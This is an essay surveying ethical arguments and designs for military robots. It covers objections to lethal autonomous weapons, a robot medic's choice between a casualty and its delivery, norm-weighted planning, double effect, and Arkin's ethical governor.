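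The loss of the machine matters too. Wood concedes in footnotes that replacing expensive equipment uses money that could have helped people elsewhere, and that there may be moral value in keeping a robot out of enemy hands. He thinks this value arguably falls short of the value of a human life. That is hard to dispute for one robot and one enemy soldier, but it is less clear over a campaign. Suppose an army has ten robots and loses one each time it spares someone it could have killed from a safe distance. After ten such encounters, its soldiers must take over the patrols, and they will shoot to protect themselves. A commander therefore can't always treat her machines as disposable, though this would not justify killing a man whom the robot could disarm at little risk.

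Wood wants the robot to ask a human for permission when only lethal force would work. He also says that the human may give blanket permission in advance, which weakens the safeguard considerably, because a commander who approves all lethal force before launch has deployed a lethal autonomous weapon. Without permission, the robot could still act, but only in ways it did not predict would be lethal. Wood admits that this caution might lead to the deaths of civilians and friendly soldiers, but he expects fewer deaths overall.

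This is the most useful of these arguments to an engineer because it describes a duty that a machine could in principle follow, which is to use the least force that will work. Wood doubts that robots can judge this in a fast and confusing fight, since the judgment is partly moral. He therefore wants designers to make the weapon non-lethal by default and leave the decision to kill to humans. He opposes a blanket ban on autonomous weapons because it would also stop the development of machines that disarm people.

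### Soldiers who held their fire

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories from soldiers' memoirs about having an enemy in their sights and not wanting to shoot. The "naked soldier" comes from Robert Graves, who saw a German bathing behind the lines in the First World War and disliked the idea of killing a naked man. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when a man ran along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this man looked too much like a fellow creature. Neither target was wounded or surrendering, so the law did not protect them. Walzer is interested in how hard it becomes to treat a man as a target once the man stops looking like a soldier, but he does not claim that Graves or Orwell had a duty to spare these men.

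Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, tells a more recent story in *Army of None* (2018). His sniper team was hiding in the Afghan mountains when a girl of five or six walked around them with some goats. The soldiers realised she had a radio and was scouting for insurgents, and fighters arrived soon afterwards. Scharre believes the law would have allowed the team to shoot her, because she was taking part in hostilities, but says nobody suggested it. He argues that a robot programmed only to follow the law would have fired. A lawyer might answer that killing her was unnecessary, since the team could have stopped her or moved, but it is disturbing that her life might depend on whether that argument succeeded.

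Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues that something is lost when no one can hold back from an attack. A soldier ordered to attack can still refuse, and many have. Once an autonomous weapon has selected its target, it attacks, and no one can revise the decision at the last moment. Leveringhaus thinks this matters even though enemy combatants have no right to be spared, because rights aren't the whole of morality. Pity and mercy can be good reasons not to kill someone whom one is permitted to kill.

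The memoirs are weaker evidence of soldiers' mercy than they first appear. Graves did not shoot the bathing German himself, but he handed his rifle to a sergeant who was a better shot, and the sergeant killed the man. Soldiers' freedom to decide whether to shoot also allows them to kill in anger. Wood cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on troops in Iraq, in which 4 per cent of soldiers and 7 per cent of marines admitted to harming non-combatants unnecessarily. Involving a human in the decision does not guarantee restraint either. Kate Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argued that people had meticulously planned some of the most shocking harm to civilians in current conflicts involving AI, and that the AI had done exactly what they asked.

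Removing emotion is not necessarily an improvement. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) note that systematic killing has long been associated with some of the darkest episodes in history, and they treat its growing appeal in military AI as a moral problem. A machine won't commit a massacre out of anger, as a soldier might, but it will carry one out if its orders and target list call for it.

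Engineers could build some of this mercy into the weapon. Scharre's case is the easier one, because a commander could order that no robot may fire at anyone who appears to be a child. If the sensors worked, that order would have saved the girl, and it would not matter to her that the mercy came from the commander. Orwell's case is harder, because no designer would think to write a rule about a man holding up his trousers. A broader rule against firing at soldiers who are unarmed and not fighting would cover both Orwell's man and the bather, but it would also protect an off-duty gun crew who will shell a town in an hour.

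Fixed rules can also be exploited. An insurgent group that knows robots never fire at children has a reason to give more children radios. A soldier's pity is harder to exploit because nobody can count on it, but that also makes it poor protection.

Leveringhaus acknowledges limits to his argument. Modern weapons already let people kill from a great distance, as when NATO pilots bombed from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war, but he replies that a pilot still has to decide to release the bomb. He accepts that his objection also applies to weapons that armies have used for years if the operator has almost no real chance to stop an attack. He also accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human choice, because the enemy was never owed mercy.

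His argument therefore puts the burden on defenders of autonomous weapons to show that the humanitarian gains are large. It supports keeping a person able to call off an attack wherever time and communications allow. It also gives armies a reason to set orders stricter than the law for any weapon that acts alone, but it doesn't justify a ban.

### Respect for the person killed

If mercy is optional, opponents of autonomous weapons need to show that these weapons deny enemy soldiers something they are owed. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) suggests that they are owed respect, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre*. Nagel holds that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him as a subject who could recognise himself as its object. Even killing in war has to be compatible with this relationship between them. On Sparrow's reading,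 the relationship also explains the rule of distinction, because an attacker who asks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that that person might have a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon chooses a target, no human has asked this about the person it is about to kill. Better accuracy would not solve this problem, because the relationship is missing even when the weapon picks a legitimate target.

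Sparrow then raises an objection to his own argument, which treats the robot as the killer. One could equally call the robot a tool that an officer uses to kill. The relationship would then be between the officer and the target, and it would resemble relationships that armies already accept. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is standing there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If respect for the target is possible in those cases, it should be possible with a robot.

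Sparrow has two answers to the comparison with mines and anonymous long-range killing. First, many people are uneasy about those too, so the comparison may count against them. Second, advocates who praise a robot's ability to make complex decisions without human input can't comfortably call it a mere instrument. But he concedes that some planned autonomous weapons will have no agency, and the strong version of his argument does not apply to them.

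Sparrow's fallback argument relies on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong because it expresses contempt, even though the dead man doesn't suffer, and what counts as contempt depends partly on shared social understandings. Sparrow cites a public opinion survey that found strong hostility to robots that are allowed to kill people. He interprets this as a widespread belief that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. If so, an officer who sends one shows disrespect even though the robot is only her tool. Sparrow thinks this is enough to support a treaty ban that would class autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, though he admits that the case is weaker than critics might like.

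Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to him in an article with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argue that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. They also argue that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, but would expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons, sending the weapons is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it.

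Leveringhaus supports the first point with the example of an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell toward enemy positions. Who dies depends on where people happen to be standing, and nobody chooses between them. A robot's selection of one combatant over another is arbitrary in much the same way. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also defend the permissibility of these weapons, but without adding up the lives saved, because they work within just war theory, which does not allow benefits to some people simply to outweigh the rights of others.

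Sparrow answered Jenkins and Purves in *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016). According to Skerker and his co-authors, he objected that his critics looked only at the civilians whom a robot spares, when the question is how it treats the people it attacks. This seems right as far as it goes, since killing fewer bystanders does not show respect for the soldier it targets. Skerker and colleagues are unconvinced, because weapons usually condemned as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, whereas a robot may kill with an ordinary bullet. But the corpse example shows that an act can be disrespectful without causing pain.

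The evidence is the weaker part of Sparrow's argument. Respect for the dead is old and deeply held, while hostility to armed robots in a survey may reflect films or fear of malfunctions, or may fade as people get used to the weapons. If it fades, Sparrow's argument weakens too. While the hostility lasts, it supports a ban but gives no reason to program moral duties into an armed robot, because a machine with a more humane targeting rule would still select the person to be killed.

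### What soldiers concede to one another

Michael Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later tried to supply the foundation they thought Sparrow's argument lacked. Purves and Jenkins had earlier defended autonomous weapons against Sparrow, so this was a partial change of side. The three begin with the *moral equality of combatants*, the doctrine that soldiers on opposing sides of a war do not wrong each other by killing, provided they follow the rules. Eggert treats this equality as a legal arrangement that tolerates wrongful killing, while some of the three hold that it is morally correct. Their argument and Eggert's therefore do not independently support the same conclusion, because if the doctrine is true, much of the killing that Eggert calls wrongful is not wrongful.

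One explanation for why a soldier's right to life doesn't protect her from enemy soldiers relies on an analogy with the police. In a just society, an officer can arrest a suspect without wronging him because everyone gives up certain rights against the police so that the police can protect everyone else. A tourist has to obey foreign police for a similar reason. In war, soldiers who volunteered can be thought of as giving up their right not to be directly attacked by enemy soldiers who serve a basically just state and follow the rules. In return, they gain permission to attack. This agreement is hypothetical, and is based on what would be reasonable given each soldier's duties and the benefits to both sides.

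The authors next argue that people can give up such a right, and so grant permission, only to someone who can bear duties, understands moral rules as moral rules and grasps what a human life is worth. They say this takes experience of one's own mortality and of caring about one's own projects. They believe a machine lacks both, even if it behaves perfectly. An officer also cannot pass her permission on to the machine, just as a client who lets an accountant see her finances has not agreed to let him send them to another firm. So an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon against people attacks them without permission and wrongs them, even if they are combatants and the weapon breaks no rule. A guided missile is different on this account because a person has selected the target.

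They consider a dilemma that threatens their whole argument. If a weapon is simple, it is only a tool, so the officer using it does the killing and has permission to. If a weapon is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it must be a moral agent, so soldiers could give up their right not to be attacked by it. In either case, no one is wronged. The authors accept the point about simple weapons but deny that the sophisticated weapon must be a moral agent. They distinguish errors of perception, such as mistaking a camera for a gun, errors of timing, such as reacting a moment too late, and errors of moral judgment, which can occur even when all the facts are clear. A machine that made far fewer errors of the first two kinds could follow the rules better than soldiers do and still have no moral understanding.

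That reply works, but the concession about simple weapons has an odd result. It implies that a sophisticated robot that checks carefully for surrender wrongs its victims in this way, while a crude device that attacks anything with the right radar signature does not, even though an enemy soldier would surely prefer to face the robot.

The model of agreement is also open to question. Under it, soldiers give up their rights on terms that serve their duties while sparing them needless suffering. If robots recognised surrender more reliably than frightened nineteen-year-olds, soldiers on both sides might reasonably extend the permission to officers who use them. The authors would answer that what matters is the capacity to understand the value of a life, however well the machine behaves. But the model alone gives sceptics little reason to accept that view, and one of the three authors admits that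 he finds being killed by a robot no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

They say they aim to explain why many people find killing by robots grotesque, and they leave open whether the objection outweighs the lives such weapons might save. If it does, armies should not use sophisticated autonomous weapons against people at all, and improving the robot's moral rules would make no difference. The objection does not apply to a robot that carries stretchers, because a wounded man need not give up any right against attack for a machine to take him to a doctor.

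## What should a robot do when helping a wounded soldier conflicts with its mission?

The objections to killing by machine do not apply to a robot that treats the wounded, but such a robot may have to choose whom to help. In one of the Navy-funded project's examples, as Rensselaer describes it, a robot medic that usually helps wounded American soldiers is taking urgently needed medicine to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a fractured femur. Stopping to treat him would delay the medicine, but he may die if the robot drives on.

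If the robot stops to help, another question is whether it may hurt the Marine for his own good. It examines him and works out that he could die from bleeding inside his thigh unless it applies traction, which means steadily pulling the broken leg straight and is very painful. Scheutz uses the same story to raise this question in *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014).

Bringsjord gave Smithsonian magazine a version in which the robot is carrying ammunition that other soldiers critically need. This is harder to judge than a delivery of medicine, where a doctor could compare the two choices by working out who is likelier to die. Ammunition saves soldiers only by letting them shoot at their attackers, so anyone comparing lives has to decide whether the attackers' lives count too. A hospital also has some idea of what an hour's delay does to a patient, but a platoon's need for ammunition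 is harder to estimate because it depends on what the enemy does next. The commander may also have reasons for the delivery that she hasn't given the robot.

### Four policies compared

In the medical case, suppose that stopping cuts the Marine's risk of death from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, but the delay adds 5 percentage points to the risk for each of four patients waiting for the medicine. On these invented figures, stopping would save an average of 0.5 lives on the road and lose 0.2 in the hospital. If twelve patients were waiting, it would still save 0.5 but lose 0.6.

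The table shows the expected deaths under four policies, counting the Marine's risk of death and the deaths that the delay causes. The last row assumes a 50% chance, also invented, that someone else reaches the Marine in time to help him as much as the robot could.

| Policy | Four patients waiting | Twelve patients waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict mission priority (drive on) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fixed rule of aid (stop) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
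| Weighted harms | 0.3 (stop) | 0.6 (drive on) |
| Call for help and drive on | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Under strict mission priority, the hospital can count on its medicine, but the policy works badly when the person who gave the order did not foresee the Marine, which will be most of the time. A fixed rule of aid is easy to program and explain, but a robot following it ignores the patients because they are out of sight. Weighing the harms does at least as well as either policy in both columns, because the robot picks whichever action is better. With these figures, it stops for the Marine if fewer than ten patients are waiting. However, weighing the harms requires figures that the other policies don't need.

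When twelve patients are waiting, calling for help without stopping is the best option, even if the chance of help arriving in time is small. When four are waiting, it is better than stopping only if that chance is above 60 per cent. The robot should therefore nearly always call for help, and weigh the harms only to decide whether to stay with the Marine as well. This depends on having a working radio and someone to send.

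One can object to adding the patients' risks together. Each of the twelve patients faces an extra risk of 5 points, while the Marine faces an extra risk of 50. Someone who thinks that the person with the most to lose has the strongest claim would stop for him, whatever the total. The Geneva rule on medical urgency follows a similar idea. The objection has a good reply when an army is choosing a policy in advance, because a soldier who doesn't know whether he will end up on the road or in the hospital has the best chance of surviving under the policy with the fewest expected deaths. The reply is weaker if some soldiers can already see that they are much more likely to be on the road.

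The calculation is barely usable when the robot is carrying ammunition. Suppose a platoon would lose fifteen soldiers if the enemy overran its position. If stopping for the Marine raises the chance of this by 2 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.3 lives and the robot should stop. If stopping raises it by 4 points, the expected loss is 0.6 lives and the robot should drive on. Nobody can estimate the chance of losing a position that precisely, and the calculation does not yet count the attackers.

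### A quick check, then slower reasoning

In the project's two-stage design, every decision would first go through the quick ethical check. Bringsjord described this to Smithsonian magazine as a checklist of clear ethical choices, such as helping any wounded soldier the robot comes upon. When the medic's camera detects the Marine, the checklist requires the robot to help, but its orders require it to deliver the medicine without delay. Since it cannot do both, a slower level of reasoning takes over. According to the Tufts HRI Lab, the level above the quick check was to combine deduction with analogy, and the levels above that would use richer and more deliberate logic. Scheutz wanted the result to be able to override the robot's planned actions while it was already moving.

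Dividing the work this way makes sense because formal proofs can take a long time and the bleeding Marine needs help quickly. The quick check is the weak point because it is vulnerable to Wallach's frames problem, the difficulty of recognizing that a situation is a moral one.

Slower reasoning also has to handle contradictions. In ordinary logics of obligation, two duties that cannot both be met imply that every action is a duty, which logicians call *normative explosion*. If the robot ought to help the Marine now and ought to deliver the medicine on time, then it ought to do both. Since doing both is impossible, and anything follows from an impossibility, the robot could derive a duty to throw the medicine away. A usable system has to detect the conflict, prevent it from implying arbitrary duties, and then resolve it.

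Bringsjord's RAIR Lab at RPI simulated a robot that has a duty to give health packs to injured soldiers and finds two of them when only one pack is available. The lab wanted to avoid a failure that Alan Winfield and his colleagues had shown in a robot running a very simple ethical program. When two people were in danger, that robot could get stuck between them and let both die. The RAIR Lab's robot detects the dilemma and first looks for a creative solution, such as cutting the pack in half. If the solution satisfies its duties well enough, the robot uses it. Otherwise, it forces itself to choose one soldier.

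Under the same procedure, the medic would look for a way to do both jobs, most obviously by radioing for an ambulance. The difficulty is judging what counts as "well enough". Half a dressing may be enough for a cut hand, but half a dose of a clotting drug may save neither man. The logic doesn't supply the medical knowledge or the standard the robot needs to judge this, so someone has to provide both. Forcing the robot to choose also doesn't ensure that it chooses well. That hardly matters when two men have equal wounds, but it matters when the choice is between the Marine and the twelve patients, whose positions are not equal.

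### Planning with weighted norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, combine logic with probability, so that a robot can choose sensibly when it cannot meet all its duties. Their method works like this:

1. An engineer describes the world as a set of states, lists what the robot can do in each one, and gives the probability that each action leads to each possible next state.
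2. Each norm gets a positive weight and a formula in a logic that has terms for "always", "eventually" and "until". An example is that it must always be true that no human is injured.
3. At every time step the robot chooses a physical action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Suspending a norm costs its weight.
4. The software looks for the plan with the lowest expected total cost.

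The total cost of a course of events, which they call its violation cost, is

$$\text{Viol} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} W_t$$

where $t$ counts the time steps, $W_t$ is the combined weight of the norms that the robot suspends at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later violations count for less. The effect is that the robot drops the least important norms for the shortest time it can.

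One test of this approach used a simulated robot vacuum cleaner with four weighted norms: keeping the rooms clean (1), not interrupting people (5), avoiding damage to itself (200) and preventing injury to humans (40,000). In one scenario, broken glass lies on the floor, and a person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step. Leaving the glass for a single step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while vacuuming it up carries a penalty of 200 for damage to the robot, so the robot vacuums. In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the telephone. It gives the warning, even if that interrupts a call, and leaves the glass where it is, for an expected penalty of about 104. This is much like radioing for help and driving on, and the robot needs no special rule to choose it, because a warning is among its available actions.

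An engineer could apply the method to the medic by assigning a weight to each person's death. With equal weights and the invented figures, the robot stops when four patients are waiting and drives on when twelve are. With four waiting, it would drive on only if each patient counted for more than two and a half times as much as the Marine. With twelve waiting, it would stop if the Marine counted for just over 1.2 times as much as a patient, so a small preference for the casualty in front of the camera, which people might overlook in a settings file, would change the decision.

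The discount factor can do the same by accident. Kasenberg and Scheutz used 0.99 per step and acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. Suppose a step lasts one minute, the Marine would die in half an hour, and the patients would die in three hours. After discounting, his 0.5 lives shrink to about 0.37, while the patients' 0.6 shrink to about 0.1. The robot would stop for him only because the patients would die later, which is a poor reason.

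The method also assumes that the robot has all the probabilities, and the computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Ten norms give 1,024 combinations of kept and suspended norms at every step, and thirty give over a billion. In *The Moral Beauty of a Disobedient Robot*, an undated article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Scheutz said that the approach so far "does not scale" and could handle only a small number of conflicting norms. A robot medic might manage with a short list, but it would still need information about everything else that matters on a battlefield road.

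Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object to putting every harm on one numerical scale. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, then ten injuries are as bad as a death, which most people don't believe. Their planner can use several moral theories at once, ranked by importance, with ties allowed. It chooses between actions by *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The planner generates possible outcomes of each action and checks whether they would give reason to regret it. An outcome is regrettable if it breaks a moral principle that another action might have kept, and if the chosen action was more likely than the alternative to break it. The planner then picks the action with the lowest probability of regret.

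The planner's test case was a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal his neighbour's, which she may need herself. The robot medic faces a similar choice, and the planner may not choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. Suppose that twelve patients are waiting and the robot's only principle is that nobody should die because of its choice. If it drives on, it has a 60 per cent chance of breaking the principle. If it stops, the chance that at least one person dies is about 51 per cent, assuming that the patients' risks are independent. So it stops, although stopping leads to more deaths on average, because the principle treats one death and three deaths as the same failure. An engineer could add a higher-ranked principle about the number of deaths. The planner removes the need for a single scale, but someone still has to choose and rank the principles.

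### May the robot cause pain?

Suppose the robot has stopped. Whether it may now apply traction is a question for the doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle about actions with both good and bad results. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, allow such an action under these conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. The good outweighs the bad by more than a set threshold.
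3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

Traction seems to pass. It meets the first condition unless a cautious designer has programmed an absolute ban on hurting patients. Cutting the risk of death by 50 percentage points justifies a good deal of pain. The robot's aim is to stop the bleeding, and the pain doesn't help it do that, since traction would work just as well on an unconscious patient. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave the fifth condition out of their formal version because it requires hard reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

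To test the fourth condition, their software removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still happens. They tried it on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the robot can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one man. The two would still survive if he weren't there, so his death is a side effect and the switch is permissible. In the other, the robot can stop the trolley only by pushing a man in front of it. The two would die without him, so the robot would be using him as a means, and the software rejects the push. The software took no more than about three seconds on either version.

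Traction looks like a case where this test goes wrong, because the man in pain is also the man whose life is at stake. If the software deletes every statement about him, there is no one left to save, so his pain would probably count as a means and the robot would let him bleed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition is not intuitive when the two effects involve the same object. They also sketch another definition, for planning software, in which an effect is a means only if a step in the plan requires it before the good result comes about. No step in treating a broken leg requires the patient to be in pain, so traction passes under this definition. An engineer who didn't try both definitions on a medical case could easily choose the one that would make the robot let the patient die.

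The doctrine of double effect is less useful for deciding whether to stop at all. The trolley simulations used a threshold of half a life. With four patients waiting, stopping is better than driving on by only 0.3 lives, so the doctrine would permit neither. A lower threshold solves the problem for four patients, but when the alternatives are nearly equal, as they are with twelve, the doctrine may still rule out both. The robot would then have no permitted action, although it has to either stop or drive on. The software also cannot handle uncertainty, so the robot would have to treat a 60 per cent risk of death as a certain death or ignore it.

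The third condition requires access to the robot's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. The cars act identically, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other satisfies the doctrine. An inspector can read the intentions of a program with explicit goals, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say verification is impossible with a black box. For agents that learned their behaviour and have no written goals, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a score, the "intention quotient", for judging whether they acted intentionally. The underlying logic isn't settled either. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a recent theory still counts some foreseen side effects as intended, and offers a weaker logic to avoid this.

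The medic has little reason to care what the robot intended if it applies traction correctly and only when doing so will save the patient. Intention matters more when someone has to predict what the robot will do next, because a robot that caused pain for its own sake would keep causing it after the bleeding stopped.

A robot could instead use a test based on Kant's ethics. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) gives a logic for checking whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone acted the same way. Murdering a rival to get a secure job fails, because no job would be secure if everyone did that. Cutting a willing patient to save his life passes, because surgery would still save lives if everyone performed it. Traction on a willing Marine should pass for the same reason, without anyone having to decide whether his pain is a means. The Marine's consent matters here, but none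 of the five conditions of double effect involves asking him. If he is conscious, the robot can ask, and his answer should usually settle whether it may hurt him. If he is unconscious, it will have to assume consent, as human medics do.

### Learned moral habits

Everything so far requires someone to write down the duties. The philosopher Don Howard, in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, doubts that anyone can write enough of them to cover a battlefield. He proposes supplementing the rules with machine learning, so that a robot develops habits of moral response much as children do. The idea comes from virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than rules or consequences. Muntean and Howard (2016), in *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, describe a system that learns from data about how people typically behave to classify actions as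 right, wrong or neutral. It is then supposed to predict the right behaviour in new situations. Their *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017) combines neural networks with evolutionary computation, and links the approach to *moral particularism*, the view that good judgment depends more on the details of each case than on general principles.

A medic of this kind would train on many examples of casualties, cargoes and decisions. It might learn to treat a pale, confused soldier differently from one who is shouting, without anyone writing a rule about it. This is an advantage over the planners, which can use only the distinctions an engineer has given them. But "how people typically behave" is a doubtful standard, because if most drivers in the training data passed enemy casualties without stopping, the robot would learn to do the same. Good data would also be scarce, because few armies record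 how a late delivery affected each patient.

According to Howard, Arkin objects that learning hides the robot's competence in a black box. The robot could not reconstruct its decision or justify it morally, and Arkin considers the ability to do so the minimum for a moral machine. Its operator also could not reliably predict what it would do. Arkin's approach is much easier to inspect. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe software that stores each constraint both in logical form and as text, and warns the operator when an action might break one.

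Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that they make up justifications afterwards when pressed. He sees no reason to demand more from robots, and points to research on explaining what neural networks do. He has a point about justification, since few human medics could fully explain why they stopped for one man and not another, and nobody concludes from this that they have no morals.

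His reply is less convincing on whether people can predict what the robot will do. A medic's odd judgment affects only the patients she meets, but an army may copy one trained network into every vehicle it owns, so that they all make the same mistake at once. A hospital planning operations also needs to know whether its medicine will arrive. An explanation the robot makes up afterwards won't help an engineer find out why it drove past a dying man. Extensive testing would help with all of these problems, provided the test conditions resemble those on the roads the robot will travel.

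Others object that people don't agree on which morality to teach robots. Howard thinks people should value moral diversity among robots as they do among humans, although he adds that states already agree on the law of war and on much of the moral theory behind it. Moral diversity seems a poor fit for robot medics, because a wounded soldier's chances should not depend on which robot finds him.

### Who sets the weights

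Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to the people who must approve a system before its use, such as its owners, regulators or the people it affects. In an army, these might be the medical service and the commanders who depend on the deliveries, who already make similar choices when they decide where to station ambulances. The contractor who writes the software should not make the choice, because it has no authority over the Marine or the patients.

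A robot might also learn the weights from what people do. Kasenberg and Scheutz had already shown how a machine could learn a norm from behaviour, and their *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) addresses cases where people's norms conflict. A driver who passes a casualty may think the cargo matters more, or may be afraid, and the robot has to work out which. Researchers have also used triage experiments to ask people directly. In either case, an advantage of writing the weights down is that an army must commit to a number that a lawyer or a doctor can challenge.

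### Wrong diagnoses

No choice of weights will help if the robot has the facts wrong. If the Marine's leg is broken but he isn't bleeding badly, stopping saves nobody and loses an average of 0.2 lives when four patients are waiting. On the invented figures, the robot should stop only if it is at least 40 per cent sure that he is bleeding badly. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave situations that a robot can only partly observe to later work, so their planner would treat its best guess as a fact.

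The robot should often examine a casualty more closely before it decides whether to treat him. Suppose it estimates a 30 per cent chance that the Marine is bleeding, and examining him takes a tenth as long as full treatment. Compared with driving on, treating him straight away would lose 0.05 lives on average, while examining him first and treating him only if he needs it would save almost 0.08. A fixed rule of aid or a checklist could include this step, but strict mission priority would rule it out.

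Mistakes about treatment are more dangerous. Traction can worsen some other injuries, so a robot that mistook one of them for a broken femur would cause severe pain and further harm. The doctrine of double effect would not prevent this, because the robot would intend only good effects and would calculate that they outweigh the pain. A human medic on a video link could catch the mistake, which is a reason to call one even when the robot stays with the soldier.

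### Enemy casualties

If the man on the road is an enemy soldier, the invented figures for his 60 per cent risk and the benefit of stopping stay the same. Under the Geneva rule on medical urgency, the robot in the health-pack case could not give the pack to a Marine merely because he is a Marine. But that rule doesn't determine whether a robot should stop for a casualty or continue with a delivery. If an army gave an enemy's life half the weight of a patient's, its robot would stop for the Marine when four patients are waiting. It would also stop for the enemy, but only narrowly, since 0.25 is more than 0.2. If the army gave the enemy's life a third of the weight, his figure would fall to about 0.17 and the robot would drive on.

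A medical service should refuse to set such a discount, and explicit weights would at least make it visible. In a learned system, the same bias could come from the training data without anyone choosing it. The RAIR Lab's work on prisoners doesn't help much here. It shows a robot reasoning that it must not hurt an enemy soldier it has captured. The robot can meet that duty by leaving him alone, but a wounded enemy might die if left alone.

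### Feigned wounds

An enemy who knows that the robot stops for casualties can lie in the road and pretend to be wounded, whether to take the medicine, capture the robot or delay it. Suppose that if he captures the robot, the loss of its cargo raises each of the four patients' risk of death by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.2 lives. Suppose also that stopping for a genuine casualty saves an expected 0.3 lives overall. The robot should then stop if the chance of a trick is below 20 per cent, and on most roads it will be far below that.

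The chance that a soldier is faking his wounds to set up an ambush won't stay fixed, which is the same problem false surrenders pose. A robot with a fixed rule of aid will fall for every trick, but raising its estimate of that chance after each ambush will lead it to drive past more soldiers who are really dying.

Calling for help did well in the table, but it is riskier here. If the casualty is bait, the call brings human medics into the ambush that the robot avoided by driving on. The robot could send pictures with its call and let a person judge, or it could go in first itself, since an army can replace a vehicle more easily than a medic. With only four patients waiting for the medicine, it might go in anyway. With twelve, going in first protects the medics but delays the medicine.

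## How would a robot limited to the laws of war decide whether to fire?

Ronald Arkin wanted to stop armed robots from firing whenever the law of war or their orders rule it out, a narrower problem than a robot medic's task of finding the best thing to do. He described his design in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, and expanded it into a book in 2009. In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, he said he did not know "how to program a robot to be good" but did know how to build in constraints that would make it refuse some orders.

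### Required by an order, forbidden by no rule

An ordinary control program works out what the robot should do next, and the ethical governor is a last check between that program and the weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, compare it to the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. In the abstract in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), Arkin also recommends building ethical constraints into the robot's behaviour from the start.

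The governor examines only lethal actions. Of all the lethal actions open to the robot, it lets through those in this set:

$$P_{\text{pass}} = \{\rho \in P_{\text{lethal}} : \text{some rule in } C_{\text{oblige}} \text{ requires } \rho \text{ and no rule in } C_{\text{forbid}} \text{ forbids it}\}$$

Here $\rho$ is a single action, such as firing a particular missile. The prohibitions in $C_{\text{forbid}}$ come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The obligations in $C_{\text{oblige}}$, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, come only from the rules of engagement. Any one prohibition blocks an action, and any one obligation requires it.

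The laws of war permit a soldier to shoot an enemy she meets but don't require it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that a robot should fire only when it is also explicitly required to, partly because such a requirement makes it easier to say who is responsible. Scharre predicted that a robot programmed only to follow the law would have shot the girl who was scouting for insurgents. Arkin's robot would have shot her only if its orders required it to attack scouts. It could still shoot the terrified conscript in the trench, because an order to engage enemy soldiers in that area would cover him.

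The software runs through these conditions in order:

1. The robot has authority to use lethal force, the target has military value, and someone has accepted responsibility.
2. The sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. If they haven't, the robot can move to get a better view.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation applies.
5. The robot can find a way to attack that keeps civilian harm within the limit for that target.

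If any condition fails, the robot does not fire. When a prohibition stops an attack, the software reports which one, so the robot or its commander can plan something else.

### Proportionality as a search

For the fifth condition, the prototype grades each target's military necessity from 1 to 5. At grade 1, the robot must not cause any collateral damage. It may cause a low level at grade 2, a medium level at grades 3 and 4, and a high level at grade 5.

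The software begins with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards any that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest expected carnage. If the carnage would still exceed what the target's grade allows, the software tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon meets these limits, the robot does not fire. This search follows what Michael Walzer calls double intention, under which an attacker must try to reduce civilian deaths and not just accept them as a side effect.

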